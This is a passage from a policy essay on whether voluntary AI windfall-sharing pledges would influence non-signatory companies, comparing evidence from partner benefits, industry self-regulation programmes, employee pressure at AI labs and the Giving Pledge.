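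The employee groups had less effect where a few local advocacy organisations held most of the movement's resources, which suggests that well-organised outsiders could do part of the employees' work. The groups may also have formed more easily in companies whose managers were already sympathetic, in which case the groups deserve somewhat less credit.

These employees were pressing their own companies, but a sharing pledge needs pressure to spread from one company to another. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford tracked the adoption of partner benefits among Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2005. When a company known for resisting activists adopted the benefits, others became more likely to follow. Adoption by a company known for giving in to activists had much less effect.

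The title refers to Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Nixon had such a strong record of opposing communism that few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. Similarly, a manager could see partner benefits at an activist-friendly company as another win for the activists, but when a company that usually ignored activists offered them, the manager had to consider that the policy might be good business.

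Briscoe and Safford's finding suggests that it also matters which firms join, whereas threshold models usually treat firms as equals and count how many have joined. If the finding applies to AI, a sharing pledge from a company that already advertises its social purpose would do little to persuade its rivals, while one from a developer known for mocking such promises could sway them as much as several of those pledges.

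Briscoe later found a similar pattern in the tactics of a campaign to make American universities stop buying clothes from sweatshops, which he, Abhinav Gupta and Mark Anner described in a summary for the LSE (2016). Disruptive tactics reduced the campaign's influence on universities it had not targeted, while tactics based on evidence increased it. When one university gave in to a sit-in, others learned mainly that sit-ins are unpleasant, whereas an argument about working conditions also applied to their own suppliers.

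Partner benefits are an encouraging precedent for the spread of a contested policy, but they were cheap, typically adding only 1% to 2% to a company's health-care costs, according to Workforce. Employers also believed they helped with recruitment. The windfall clause, by contrast, takes half of the profit in its top band. Employees also wanted partner benefits for themselves and their colleagues, whereas a sharing pledge would give money to strangers. At an AI company, where many employees own shares, some of that money would otherwise have been theirs. Even with these advantages, partner benefits took about 16 years to reach half of the Fortune 500.

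### Employee pressure at AI companies

Employees have already forced large companies to change course on AI. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The protest spread to other companies more successfully than Google's policy did. Microsoft employees soon objected to their employer's military work, but Microsoft continued to sell to the armed forces. Google's employees changed what their company did for several years, but in 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Meanwhile, the data company Palantir had taken over work on Maven. A sharing pledge won in the same way could shift income from the signatory to a firm that never signed.

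OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees' threat to leave OpenAI would have been much weaker without Microsoft's offer to hire them, but the pressure did not change any rival's conduct. The employees were also defending their own interests, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A campaign for a sharing pledge would ask many of the same people to accept a lower value for their shares, so it could not count on nearly as much support.

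In 2026, employee pressure has been mostly about safety. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his post on X: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

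This is the best AI example of pressure that crossed between companies, at least in what their leaders said. Later that month, Altman, Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for AI development to slow down. Chapman places this agreement after Coxon's resignation, though the order of events doesn't prove that he caused it. She also lists the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown as of mid-October, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Donald Trump. A chief executive can safely call for everyone to slow down, or to share AI's gains, because their own company gives up nothing unless the others agree.

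Staff have organised in larger numbers too. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The signatures are evidence of pressure inside OpenAI, but they don't show whether any other company felt it.

Tomek Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, wrote the letter because OpenAI had just dismissed them. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what information was involved.

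The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

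The public evidence does not settle who is right, and neither account suggests that another developer changed its conduct in response. But Balesni's work was one way a standard could pass from one company to another. If employees now think such contact could get them fired, as the three researchers fear, fewer standards will spread that way, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

### Customers, reputation and voters

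Customers have less direct power than employees, and boycotts rarely work by reducing sales. Brayden King, who studies activism at Northwestern University, found that activists win some concession in about one in four boycotts that the national media report. *It's time to talk to the activists* (CorpComms Magazine, 2021) also reports his finding that even people who publicly support a boycott seldom change what they buy.

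Reputation seems to explain the concessions better. In a 2008 study that Chuang and colleagues cite, King found that companies were more likely to give in to a boycott after their reputations had declined. King also examined 300 large corporations with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of King's business school, reports that the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to make initial responses that led to larger reforms. King suggests that managers may at first only want protection from the next attack, but end up creating a way for change to happen inside the company.

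With a sharing pledge, this kind of pressure tends to fall on the wrong firms. Fortune (2025) explained that activists often choose companies that champion social responsibility, because they can accuse them of hypocrisy, and companies that share their values, because those are more likely to concede. A signatory that pays a little late would be an easy target, while an outsider has no broken promise for campaigners to expose. Fortune also notes that pressure on an influential firm can affect the rest of its sector, so a campaign might do better to start with the likely winner than with the company easiest to embarrass.

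Public opinion probably matters most through the law. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI.

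Those results should worry a company that is counting on Congress to leave it alone. But people can support protecting workers without supporting a tax on windfalls, and the published findings include nothing on sharing profits or on company pledges. A voter who wants to protect truck drivers, for example, might favor banning driverless trucks rather than paying the drivers a share of the proceeds. One of the people interviewed about the poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) was a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job.

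The poll also shows why strong opinions may not make a law likely. On handling AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. Since neither party has a clear lead in trust, neither has an obvious reason to campaign on AI, and a legislator who proposed a windfall tax would be asking voters to trust Congress with the money.

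## The view that pledges leave outsiders untouched or shield them

Sceptics give four independent reasons to doubt that approval or pressure will influence the company that ends up with the money. Firms sign when signing is easy for them, so other firms learn little from it. Many signatories don't change their behaviour. A pledge can persuade the public that a law is unnecessary. Finally, a company far enough ahead in AI may no longer need anyone's approval.

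### Cheap signatures

The selection argument follows from the Oxford report's arithmetic. If signing the windfall clause costs a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall about $650 million today, it costs a firm with a 20% chance about $13 billion. If the weaker firm signs, the stronger one learns only that the pledge suited a company that will probably never pay, which is a poor reason to take on a cost 20 times as large.

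Companies may ignore a rival's example even when following it would save them money. Lyon describes a project at the chemical company Dow that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then invited 65 other firms to take part in similar projects, and none accepted. Dow may have had unusually easy savings to make, in which case the selection argument applies to Dow as well.

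The best reply to this view is that a voluntary scheme can affect outsiders without persuading them of anything. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a factory could pay for an independent audit and, if it met the legal pollution limits, receive a certificate that exempted it from government inspections for at least two years. The number of certified plants grew from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, Foster and Gutierrez (2016) concluded that the plants with the lowest compliance costs in each sector obtained certificates, as a sceptic would expect. Satellite estimates of air quality suggested that certification did little to reduce those plants' own emissions. Total emissions still fell, apparently because inspectors could concentrate on the uncertified plants.

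Suppose inspectors can visit 20 of 100 plants a year, and the fine for breaking pollution limits is 100. A plant that ignores the limits expects to pay 20, so it will clean up only if that costs less than 20. If 50 clean plants then obtain certificates, inspectors can make all 20 visits among the other 50. The chance of a visit doubles to 40%, so any plant that can clean up for less than 40 has a reason to do so.

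Legislators could use a sharing pledge in a similar way, by looking hardest at the leading developer that refuses to sign. But the Mexican inspectors enforced limits that already applied to every plant. Without a law that requires AI companies to share a windfall, officials could identify the likely winner but would have nothing to enforce against it.

### Promises without inspection

A pledge can also fail among its own signatories. If they endorse it without changing their behavior, which sociologists call decoupling, outsiders who copy them will probably do the same.

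The American chemical industry provided an early large test of voluntary pledges. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. But companies set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

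Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American factories had to report their toxic releases to the government, so the researchers could measure pollution without relying on the programme's own reports. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous substances as equal to 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry.

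The firms that took part were larger, better known and more polluting for their sector than those that did not, which complicates the selection argument. Joining was easy for them because the programme required so little, not because they were already clean.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

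After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points in the firm-level estimates, while members' rose by less than 2. In the plant-level estimates, members' improvement did speed up, but only about half as much as non-members'. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, the programme changed outsiders' conduct more than its members', which is close to the opposite of what sceptics predict.

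The evidence for that reading is thin. The study had no comparison industry, so other changes around 1990 could explain the acceleration. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the whole industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

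A decade later, the UN Global Compact provided another test. A company joins when its chief executive sends a letter supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must then report its progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports, and until 2009 a company could go four years without filing one before the UN removed it. The Compact's founders expected members to learn from one another.

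Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American companies, 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. They used commercial ratings that count "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company can gain a strength fairly cheaply, for example by starting a recycling programme or publishing a human rights policy. Removing a concern, such as hazardous waste or labour abuses among suppliers, usually costs much more.

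The researchers compared each member's ratings before and after it joined with the change among non-members over the same years. Joining was associated with about 1.1 extra strengths per company, but also about 0.5 extra concerns. Members were doing more of the low-cost things while their serious problems grew. The pattern held, but was about a third smaller, when the researchers matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profitability.

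Whether membership caused the problems is less clear. Companies that joined already had more concerns than others, and some may have joined because they expected worse trouble. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule this out by using the number of other members in a company's sector to predict whether it would join. This method fails if trouble across a sector both pushes firms to join and worsens their ratings. With 42 members, a few bad cases could also strongly affect the results. But the study found no sign that joining reduced costly problems, which is what a supporter of the Compact needed to show.

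Defenders of voluntary programmes can reply that both programmes lacked outside checks. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, usually has them. To be certified, a plant must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan to correct problems and keep its management system running. It may declare its own compliance, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages independent audits. Setting up and auditing the system can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

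*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by Potoski and Prakash, compared certified and uncertified plants among nearly 3,700 regulated under the US Clean Air Act. After accounting for earlier violations and for which plants chose to join, it found that certified plants spent less time in breach of the law than they would have without certification. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, also by Prakash and Potoski, found that certified plants polluted less on average. Other studies have reached different conclusions, including one that found no improvement in British plants' regulatory performance. Potoski and Prakash only conjecture that audits explain the better results, since they did not compare audited plants with self-audited ones.

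Responsible Care offers better evidence for the value of audits, because the same programme ran first without third-party monitoring and then, from 2005, with it. Berliner and Prakash cite a later study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes also need someone who can discipline members, such as campaigners or a government that might regulate. American nuclear operators had both audits and someone to discipline them. Their industry institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

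A sharing pledge that sets rates and dates should be easier to check than a promise to manage chemicals responsibly, because listed companies already publish audited profits. Audits could therefore resolve much of the decoupling argument for signatories. They would not directly affect a firm that never signed, although outsiders would at least see real payments instead of announcements.

### How a pledge could protect an outsider

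Selection and decoupling would at worst make a pledge useless, but preemption would make it harmful, because the pledge would reduce demand for a law that would have bound everyone. Models of regulatory threats show why firms might want this, but they assume that a partial measure will satisfy the public.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested that assumption in experiments on how American voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. The bird-conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The response of activists and officials is striking, since one might expect them to recognise a weak promise more readily than the average voter.

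An outsider can benefit from this without doing anything. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes the related point that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the costs often fall on the whole industry. If voters cannot tell AI companies apart, a generous pledge by three of them could improve the reputation of a fourth that promised nothing.

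The loss to the public could be large. The outsider in the earlier example has a profit of $2.4 trillion a year and a 40% chance of facing a 30% tax. If other firms' pledges reduce that chance to 30%, the public's expected revenue from the outsider falls by $72 billion a year. A signatory earning $1.2 trillion a year would owe $10.8 billion under the windfall clause, so almost seven signatories of that size would be needed to replace the lost revenue. The size of the reduction is invented, but whatever its size, signatories too small to owe anything would replace none of the loss.

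The best reply also comes from the experiments, where the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A pledge that the leading AI developer refuses to sign should therefore reduce support for a law less, and campaigners could cite the refusal as a reason to pass one. By this reasoning, the most dangerous pledge is one so undemanding that every company signs it, although people who judge pledges by the number of signatories would probably consider it a success.

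People's views about environmental rules may not carry over to a tax on AI profits either. Pollution is often hard to see, whereas newspapers would report every quarter on a company earning 2% of the world's economic output. Those reports might leave the public dissatisfied with a pledge it had earlier accepted.

But by that point a law could be much harder to pass. In the economic model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years may be tolerable when the problem is packaging or paint, but if it lasted until one AI company had trillions of dollars to spend on lobbying, the chance to pass a law might be gone. Signatories could reduce this risk by promising to support a law with the same rates as their pledge.

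### A winner that needs nobody

The argument from power is about the winner after it has won. It has three premises:

1. Companies follow norms mainly because they need things from people who can withhold them.
2. A company with a very large lead in AI would need those things much less.
3. Nothing that happened before it took the lead would still constrain it.

If all three hold, norms lose their force just as the gains become large enough to matter.

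There is decent evidence that companies follow norms because they need other people. Potoski and Prakash argue that firms join voluntary programmes for the rewards that customers, shareholders, neighbours and campaigners can give, such as buying a product or not organising a protest. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care when its reputation was collapsing, and the firms with the best-known names were especially likely to take part. Still, some owners give money away because they think they should. A founder who controlled the winning AI company could share its gains without any pressure, but nobody can rely on that.

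The claim that a winner would need others less is more plausible for some groups, such as employees and investors, than for others. If AI systems did most of the research, a mass threat to quit, like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023, would have far less effect. A firm with trillions of dollars in profit would not need to raise money from investors, and its existing shareholders would generally prefer to keep the gains.

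A company making a profit of $2.4 trillion a year would still need customers, since other people must pay it at least that much. It might manage to ignore any one buyer, but not all of them, and their governments could tax or block the sales. It would also need electricity, land, and courts that enforce its contracts. A lead is rarely total, and while a close competitor exists, staff and customers can leave for it. However, profits this large probably mean that competition is weak, so the sceptics' case is stronger in the outcome that a sharing pledge is meant for.

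The amount owed would also grow much faster than the firm's profit. Under the clause's illustrative rates, a company whose profit doubles from 1% to 2% of world product would owe about 23 times as much. Employees and customers who could shame a company into paying the smaller amount might be unable to make it pay the larger one.

The weakest premise is that nothing done earlier would still constrain the winner. A company that has given away 1% of its profits for a decade has staff, recipients and accounts organized around giving. A charter can bind managers who would not have written it, and a tax passed while the industry was small stays in force until someone repeals it.

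Not all of these constraints apply to an outsider. By definition, it has no sharing pledge in its charter, and a company can abandon even its own published principles, as Google did when it removed its ban on AI weapons. Habit would help only if the outsider had started giving before it pulled ahead. Only a law passed earlier clearly applies to a company that never promised anything. That law could still bind the company after its rise if the government remained strong enough to enforce it and the company failed to get it repealed. The argument from power is therefore a good reason not to rely on approval alone, and a better reason to pass a law before any company has won.

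### Where the three views disagree

No AI company has had a windfall yet, so nobody can test these views directly. Parts of them can be tested against pledges and sharing rules in other fields, and against the wealth-sharing offers that AI companies made in 2026. The table shows what to expect if each view is right.

| Question | Norm cascade | Pressure and law | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the largest actors join? | Yes, once enough others have | Only if refusing costs them more | Rarely, because they have most to lose |
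| Do outsiders change their conduct? | Yes, as expectations change | Yes, if someone can penalise them | No, or for unrelated reasons |
| Do commitments become law? | Often, after most of the field accepts them | Yes, if legislators use them as a draft | Less often, because the commitment reduces demand for a law |
| Do sharing rules reach those who refuse them? | Partly, through the wish for approval | Only where a government has power over them | No |
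| Do AI companies copy one another? | Yes, including the amounts | Yes, when staff or legislators demand it | They copy announcements more than payments |

Some outcomes would fit more than one view. For example, a company that copied its rival's pledge a week before a vote on a windfall tax might have wanted approval or feared the tax. If the vote failed, what the company did next would be better evidence of its motive.

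## Do the richest join, and do those who stay out change? The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge is a public promise by billionaires to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched it in 2010. By July 2026, more than 250 people from 30 countries had signed, according to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

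The Giving Pledge differs from an AI sharing pledge in two ways. Most signatories already had their fortunes when they signed, whereas an AI company can promise to share a windfall it will probably never earn. That should make billionaires more reluctant to sign. But their promise has no legal force, nobody checks it, and they can put off paying until they die, so they give up very little when they sign.

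The founders made the terms easy on purpose. *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019) recounts that the Gateses had considered asking people to give big, give smart, give now and give to reduce inequities. Buffett objected that he didn't like preaching to others, so they settled for promoting more giving. Bill Gates described the 50% threshold as a "low bar" that would encourage people to join.

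### A growing list and a flat share

Fewer families joined the Giving Pledge after its first five years. TechCrunch's *The billionaires made a promise* cites New York Times figures showing that 113 families signed in the first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that. Only four signed in 2024. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 14 signed in 2025.

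Other counts differ slightly from these. *Why Give Away your Wealth?* (Sadeh, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2014) puts the total at 127 by May 2014, which is already more than 113. But those counts also show the slowdown. The list grew by about 82 names between the end of 2013 and May 2019, and by only 52 in the next six years.

Meanwhile, the number of American billionaires more than doubled. The first and last rows below come from *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a research centre that favours higher taxes on wealth. The middle row is from Sadeh and colleagues, who used a different list of billionaires, so the small rise it suggests may not be real.

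| Year | American billionaires | Signatories among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 404 | 57 | 14% |
| 2013 | 472 | 76 | 16% |
| 2025 | 876 | 110 | 13% |

The first share is slightly too high, because at least five of the 57 were not on the Forbes list of billionaires when they signed. The last is slightly too low, because people who give away enough money stop being billionaires and drop out of the count. Seven of the original households probably dropped out this way, but adding them back still leaves the share at about 13%.

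If the early signatures had set off a norm cascade, the share of billionaires who signed should have risen. If instead 14% of billionaires would sign regardless of what others did, growth in the number of billionaires alone would have raised the number of signatories from 57 to about 124. It rose only to 110, so the increase is no evidence that the norm spread.

The pledge also grew by opening to people outside the United States in 2013. They seem to account for about 34 of that year's 41 new names. The share of American billionaires who signed never came near the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point.

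The signatures may have had some influence even though the share stayed flat, since it might have fallen without them. But the founders had to recruit people one at a time. One early signatory recalled that Gates pursued him for a couple of years, and in 2026 Buffett was still contacting possible members himself.

Studies of who signed the Giving Pledge found that richer billionaires were more likely to sign. Sadeh and colleagues found that each extra $10 billion of wealth was associated with a chance of signing about 7 percentage points higher. Self-made billionaires were 19 percentage points more likely to sign than heirs. *The Charity of the Extremely Wealthy*, from FREE Policy Briefs, summarises a worldwide analysis in which someone with $15 billion was roughly 50% more likely to sign than someone with $4 billion.

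The American result is a little fragile. The richest person in that sample was Gates, who founded the pledge, and when the researchers sorted billionaires into four wealth groups, the top group's higher rate of signing was not statistically significant. Several of the world's 20 richest people had also declined by 2019, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Still, great wealth clearly did not stop people from signing a promise they could keep after death, though it might well stop them from signing one that required annual payments.

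### What the signatories have given

Collins and colleagues measured progress by dividing each household's charitable giving by the sum of that giving and its remaining wealth. Laura and John Arnold had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so their figure was 62%. Of the 57 original American households, 32 were still billionaires in 2025. These 32 had given 17.8% on average, and only the Arnolds had given more than half.

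Their combined wealth had nevertheless grown by 283% since 2010 (166% after inflation), or about 9% a year, even after their giving. A signatory who waits therefore owes more each year and has to give very quickly to keep up. The windfall clause largely avoids this problem because the firm gives a share of each year's profit as it earns it.

No living signatory has broken the promise, because each can still keep it through a bequest. The 22 American signatories who have died, 14 of them from the original group, are a fairer test. Counting bequests, eight had given at least half of their wealth and 13 had not, although some estates were still unsettled. The report does not account for the other one. On average, those who died had given 43%.

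Tax law seems to have done more than the Giving Pledge to get Albert Ueltschi's money to charity. Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation safety, signed the pledge in 2012, a month before he died. According to Collins and colleagues, his will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no estate tax when he died. Congress had let that tax lapse in 2010 but had restored it by 2012, so the charities got their money.

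*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) states in its headline that only 9 of 256 billionaires followed through, but Collins and colleagues assessed only the original American signatories and those who had died. Their estimates are also rough. They put the combined wealth at death of the 14 original signatories who had died at $59 billion, but the total for all 22 deceased signatories, which includes those 14, at $43.4 billion.

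The Giving Pledge told Fortune that the report relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint about foundations is mistaken, because Collins and colleagues credit the original signatories with about $206 billion in gifts, of which about $164 billion went to private foundations. Their criticism is that foundations can hold money for years before working charities receive it. A company that paid its windfall into a fund it controlled would be open to the same criticism.

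The complaint about incomplete data is fair. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that provide an immediate tax deduction and let the donor choose recipients later. These funds do not have to name their donors, and other people give anonymously. The true averages are therefore probably higher than the estimates, though nobody knows by how much.

### Whether outsiders gave more

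The pledge could have changed what other billionaires thought they should do even if its signatories kept it badly. No published study seems to have tested this, or even compared signatories' giving with that of similar people who never signed. Sadeh and colleagues examined who signs and what reasons they give. Coupé and Monteiro, who wrote the worldwide analysis, did look at actual gifts, but they compared self-made billionaires with heirs.

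As of 2019, the Gates Foundation, whose staff ran the Giving Pledge, had never formally evaluated it. Bill Gates had said soon after the launch that nobody would ever be able to measure how much more the group got people to give. In a ten-year review of the pledge, Schmitz also found its impact hard to assess, partly because it is voluntary.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories would not isolate the pledge's effect, because many early signatories were already major donors. In 1997, Ted Turner promised $1 billion to support the United Nations, and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar announced soon after the company went public in 1998 that he would give away most of his fortune. A useful study would track the same people's giving before and after 2010, which could show whether non-signatories gave more after their friends or business partners signed.

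The available totals show no obvious surge in giving. The Chronicle cites a study by the consultancy Bridgespan, which found that about 2,000 American families with at least $500 million each gave away about 1.2% of their assets in 2017. Inside Philanthropy's *Vague Pledges Notwithstanding, Top Billionaires Remain a Stingy Lot* (2023) reports Forbes's 2023 scores for the richest Americans, which imply that 268 of the 353 people scored had given less than 5% of their wealth. Only 11 had given more than 20%. Without comparable figures from before 2010, however, we can't rule out that the rich would have given even less if the pledge had not existed.

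George Soros is the most generous well-known person who never signed. He attended the private dinner in 2009 at which the founders first discussed the idea. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that he has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984. Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. Soros shows that a person can share a fortune without a pledge, but the Giving Pledge cannot explain why he began, because he started 26 years before it existed.

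Bezos is a more plausible example of a non-signer influenced by the pledge, because much of his known giving came later. He had already declined to sign when he promised $2 billion to charity in the late 2010s. His former wife, MacKenzie Scott, signed in 2019, and her fortune also comes from Amazon shares, so the two are an unusually close match. Angelo reports that Scott gave away $7.2 billion in 2025, more than Forbes estimates Bezos has given in his life.

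If the pledge created a norm that reached Bezos, it was much weaker than whatever motivated Scott. But the pledge may not have motivated her either, since someone who already meant to give quickly would have been happy to sign. Bezos could have given for many reasons, including public criticism of his wealth. Comparing two people, however well matched, can't separate the effect of a promise from the character of the person making it.

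Refusing to sign does not seem to have harmed those who refused, even people close to the founders. Charlie Munger, Buffett's business partner for decades, declined to sign and once said that the retailer Costco did more for civilisation than the Rockefeller Foundation. If the prospect of signatories' approval did not persuade Munger, it probably had little effect on billionaires who hardly knew them.

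The pledge's defenders make the more modest claim that it "helped build norms where few existed" in its early years, as Taryn Jensen, its interim leader, told Fortune. This claim is most plausible outside the United States. Gates wrote about philanthropy in China's official People's Daily, and Azim Premji, the first Indian to sign, has given $21 billion. Even Chuck Collins, who led the critical report, said the pledge had "set a bar" for engaging billionaire donors, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

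Pressure from family members may be another route. In *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge says children*, Fore (2026) describes heirs who are pressing their elders to give faster. One of the organisers is Katherine Lorenz, granddaughter of the oilman George Mitchell. He signed the pledge, but Collins and colleagues estimate that he had given only about 17% of his wealth. The pledge's own group for heirs consists of signatories' children and grandchildren, however, so it mainly presses families that have already pledged.

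### The campaign to unsign

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that the investor Peter Thiel had privately urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw. He called the pledge an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club", referring to Gates's past contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He also said that the pledge had run out of energy and that most of the signatories he had spoken to regretted joining.

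Thiel's main political argument was that the money would go to left-wing causes. *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Thiel warned Musk, who had signed, that Gates would give Musk's fortune to "left-wing nonprofits". By Thiel's account, Musk asked whether he was supposed to give it to his children instead. The warning misrepresents the Giving Pledge, which collects no money and lets signatories choose their own causes. A conservative could keep the promise by funding conservative charities.

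Thiel and his allies also argue that people give back best by building successful businesses, according to Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*. This view could do more damage than the attack on Gates, because a billionaire who accepts it can keep everything and still feel generous. In *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'*, the economist Cowen (2026) also welcomed the retreat from the pledge, arguing that it had always favoured image over substance.

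Few people have visibly left. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019, but his letter disappeared from the pledge's website in mid-2024 without public explanation. The American Bazaar reports that Thiel sent Armstrong a congratulatory note, though that does not show that Thiel persuaded him. In 2025 Larry Ellison of Oracle said he was "amending" his commitment to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures. Musk was still among the signatories that Collins and colleagues named that July.

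Thiel probably did not cause the decline in new signatures, which began years before his campaign became public, and more people signed in 2025 than in 2024. He seems to have taken advantage of a norm that was already weak, and it is too early to know whether he has weakened it further.

The pledge's organisers have little power to enforce it. They have removed at least two signatories from the website, including Sam Bankman-Fried after prosecutors charged him with fraud, but apparently never anyone for giving too little. Signatories can leave whenever they like, as could the Anthropic founders who made the 80% pledge described in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Embarrassment is the main deterrent to leaving. Thiel told the Times that some people who stay feel "sort of blackmailed", because they fear the public reaction if they renounce the promise.

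He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has polled the signatories. But if he is right, the norm is fragile in the way Sunstein described, and Thiel adds to the danger by rewarding people who leave with congratulations. A binding windfall clause would be much harder to undo this way.

The pledge also depends heavily on its founders' reputations. In June 2026, as scrutiny of Gates's links to Epstein grew, Buffett broke from a separate "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*). He still defends the Giving Pledge as "quite a success". But an AI sharing pledge associated with one company or chief executive could lose support just as quickly if that company fell out of favour.

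In December 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested a different reason for the early enthusiasm. He said wealthy people had signed because they feared the public would come after them with pitchforks, and called the pledge well intentioned but "very amorphous" (Fortune, 2025). No one has tested this explanation either, though it fits the timing, since the pledge began soon after the 2008 financial crisis. If Bessent is right, signatures became rarer because billionaires felt safer, and renewed talk of taxing them might do more to revive the pledge than appeals to generosity.

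Thiel's campaign may matter most to people who never signed. In 2010, a billionaire who refused had to explain why he would not join Gates and Buffett. A billionaire who refuses now can say that the pledge is outdated or political, or that his company is his gift to the world, and can name several prominent people who agree. An AI company that wanted to keep its windfall could use the last argument almost unchanged.

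## Do firms without a pledge change conduct? Corporate climate targets

Corporate climate targets are easier to study than the Giving Pledge because researchers can estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of thousands of companies with targets and thousands without. They can also see which companies buy from which, so they can trace how one firm's promise affects another.

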